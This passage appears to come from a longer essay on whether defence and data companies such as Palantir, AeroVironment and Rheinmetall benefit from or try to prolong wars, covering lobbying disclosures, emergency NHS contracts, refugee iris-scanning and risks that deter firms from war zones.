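Lobbying records are the obvious place to look for evidence that firms act to start or prolong wars. In the United States, lobbyists must report every quarter the money involved, the bills and issues they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted. Palantir spent more than $5 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Its reports and Anduril's mostly list the yearly defence bills, which any arms company would want to influence even in peacetime. But the law doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which side they took or what they said, so a company could lobby for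 a longer war without its reports showing it.

Lobbying registers in other countries vary. Britain's covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff. Germany's covers both, and since 2024 it has required lobbyists to upload their main position papers, so it is the most promising of the three for finding out what a drone company asked for. No known filing in any of them contains a request for a war to begin or continue, but such a request would be very surprising.

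Lobbying for more military aid to Ukraine is very weak evidence that a company wants a longer war. A company that did want one would probably lobby for aid, but so would a company that wanted Ukraine to win quickly, and so does the Ukrainian government. More weapons might prolong the fighting by preventing a surrender, or shorten it by persuading Russia that it cannot win.

There is some historical evidence that companies try to influence wars, and weaker evidence that they succeed. Between 1934 and 1936, a US Senate committee under Gerald Nye investigated whether arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the First World War. It found bribery and enormous profits, but did not show that the companies had caused American entry. The United Fruit Company lobbied Washington against Guatemala's government, which had taken some of the company's land, before the CIA helped overthrow that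 government in 1954. Historians still disagree about how much the lobbying mattered compared with fear of communism.

In 2017, Prince publicly urged the Trump administration to hand much of the war in Afghanistan to private contractors, and his own business was an obvious candidate for the work. He argued that contractors would be cheaper and would finish sooner, but the government turned him down. This is a clear example of a businessman trying to shape a war from which he might profit, though the war had already lasted sixteen years and he said he wanted to end it.

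For most companies, trying to bring about or prolong a war wouldn't be worth the money. Suppose another year of war would bring a drone maker $50 million, and its lobbying could raise the chance of that year by one in ten thousand. The lobbying would then be worth $5,000 to the company, which would do much better to spend its money trying to win another contract. The same lobbying would be worth $500,000 to a hundred such companies combined, but each would prefer that the others paid for it.

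This reasoning doesn't apply to an owner or adviser who can reach a president directly, because such a person might shift the odds by much more than one in ten thousand. These conversations rarely appear in any register. The available evidence strongly supports the claim that AI firms enter wars, and it also supports the claim that some kinds of company gain from longer ones. There is almost no direct evidence that AI firms start or prolong wars, and most of the records that might settle the question don't exist.

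### The £1 pandemic contract

A government may also take what it is offered in emergencies other than war. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, NHS England hired Palantir for £1 to help build a data store that would show officials where patients, beds and ventilators were. That December, Palantir received a two-year contract worth £23.5 million without an open competition, and in 2023 its consortium won the much larger contract to link hospitals' data.

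Palantir's offer of free help to the health service looks like part of a planned sequence. The price made sense for the company because it already had the software, so its main cost was its engineers' time. A health service in an emergency was also unlikely to complain publicly about free help, and if the work succeeded, Palantir would have experience that no rival had. The company had wanted to work with the health service before the emergency. In July 2019 Louis Mosley, who runs its British business, hosted a dinner for the chair of NHS England.

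Palantir won the 2023 contract in a competitive tender, however, and may have had the best product. The pandemic work probably still helped, since officials had spent more than three years learning the company's software, and bidders new to the data would have had to persuade them to start again. The pandemic work also lost Palantir some goodwill. The campaigning news site openDemocracy sued over the December contract, and in 2021 the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic.

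Palantir also offered the Greek government its software for free in the same month, March 2020, and the government accepted. The public learned of the agreement only in December, when opposition politicians asked why it had not been published and what Palantir was doing with the data. The government ended the arrangement, and no large contract followed. Britain and Greece differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the two cases show that a free offer in a crisis gives a company an opportunity that can be worth hundreds of millions of pounds or nothing.

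### Technology trials on refugees

Aid agencies have tried new technology on people who have even less power to refuse than hospital patients. From 2002 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, scanned the irises of Afghans returning home from Pakistan so that nobody could collect a travel grant twice. A computer compared each new scan with all the stored ones, and the agency refused anyone with a match. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a Danish researcher, has described this as an experiment on refugees, because nobody had tried the technology on so many people before.

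A tiny error rate matters when a system makes so many comparisons. Suppose two strangers' irises match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. By the time the agency had scanned a million people, the computer would have compared about 500 billion pairs and wrongly refused about 500 people. A family that loses its grant this way cannot easily prove the machine wrong, and reporters are unlikely to hear about it, so q in the decision rule is close to zero.

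Firms gain less from aid work than from war, though, because aid agencies have much less money than armies. Since 2017 the World Food Programme has let Syrian refugees in Jordan's Azraq camp pay for groceries with an eye scan, using equipment from IrisGuard, and has recorded the purchases on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The agency and its donors had their own reasons to want this, as they hoped to save bank fees and prevent fraud. In 2019 the programme announced a five-year partnership with Palantir, worth $45 million, to analyse its supply chains. More than 60 organisations and individuals objected, and the agency replied that Palantir would not get data that could identify the people it feeds.

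Such systems can harm refugees long after the supplier has finished its work. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar personal data, including fingerprints, that UNHCR had helped to collect from Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar's army. No company's reputation suffered for this, so a supplier deciding whether to work in another camp would have had no reason to take it into account.

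### What keeps firms away

Most technology companies never operate in a war zone, and those that do risk attacks on their buildings and staff. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit a factory in Mukachevo, in the far west of Ukraine, where the American electronics company Flex made civilian goods, and injured more than a dozen people. The same month Russia struck a drone plant that the Turkish company Baykar was building near Kyiv. A company can insure a building, at a price, but it may struggle to find engineers who will work in one that Russia wants to destroy.

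Governments can also punish a supplier for wars it isn't fighting in. China sanctioned AEVEX in January 2025 in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. The sanctions bar the company from trade with China, the main source of cheap drone parts, according to *What AEVEX Corp. told the SEC could break it*, a summary of the company's filings. AEVEX gets about three quarters of its funded orders from the US government, so it had little choice about which side to supply.

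A supplier's own government can also stop its work. AeroVironment received stop-work orders on contracts for foreign armies when American aid priorities changed, though Washington soon lifted them. The company also says that more of its American military work is funded through urgent requests from commanders than through programmes of record, which makes future funding harder to predict. An army may stop using a product it adopted during a war once the need is no longer urgent.

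AeroVironment has responded by buying other businesses, including BlueHalo, a maker of space, laser and counter-drone systems, in May 2025. The share of its revenue from abroad fell from 52 to 28 percent in a year, mainly because BlueHalo sells mostly to Americans. AeroVironment described the year as its strongest financially and had $1.2 billion of funded orders still to fill. It says it diversified partly to be less vulnerable if overseas operations decline. Spending heavily on this protection implies that the company thinks peace is possible, and it gives the company less reason to regret peace if it comes.

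Companies can leave easily, which is a worry for Ukraine. Bienvenue and colleagues cite analysts who fear that firms providing essential digital tools may switch allegiance if they can make more money elsewhere. This is almost the opposite of the complaint about war profiteers, and it may be more pressing for a government under invasion.

In contrast to AeroVironment, Rheinmetall plans to sell its civilian car-parts business and make only military equipment, to meet demand from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to Baird Maritime's *Rheinmetall shares drop as 2026 profit, cash flow forecast falls short*. It expected sales to rise from €9.9 billion in 2025 to at least €14 billion in 2026. After the sale, Rheinmetall would lose less business from a wartime scandal because it will have no carmakers among its customers to put off, but it would lose more from a lasting peace because it will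 depend entirely on military sales.
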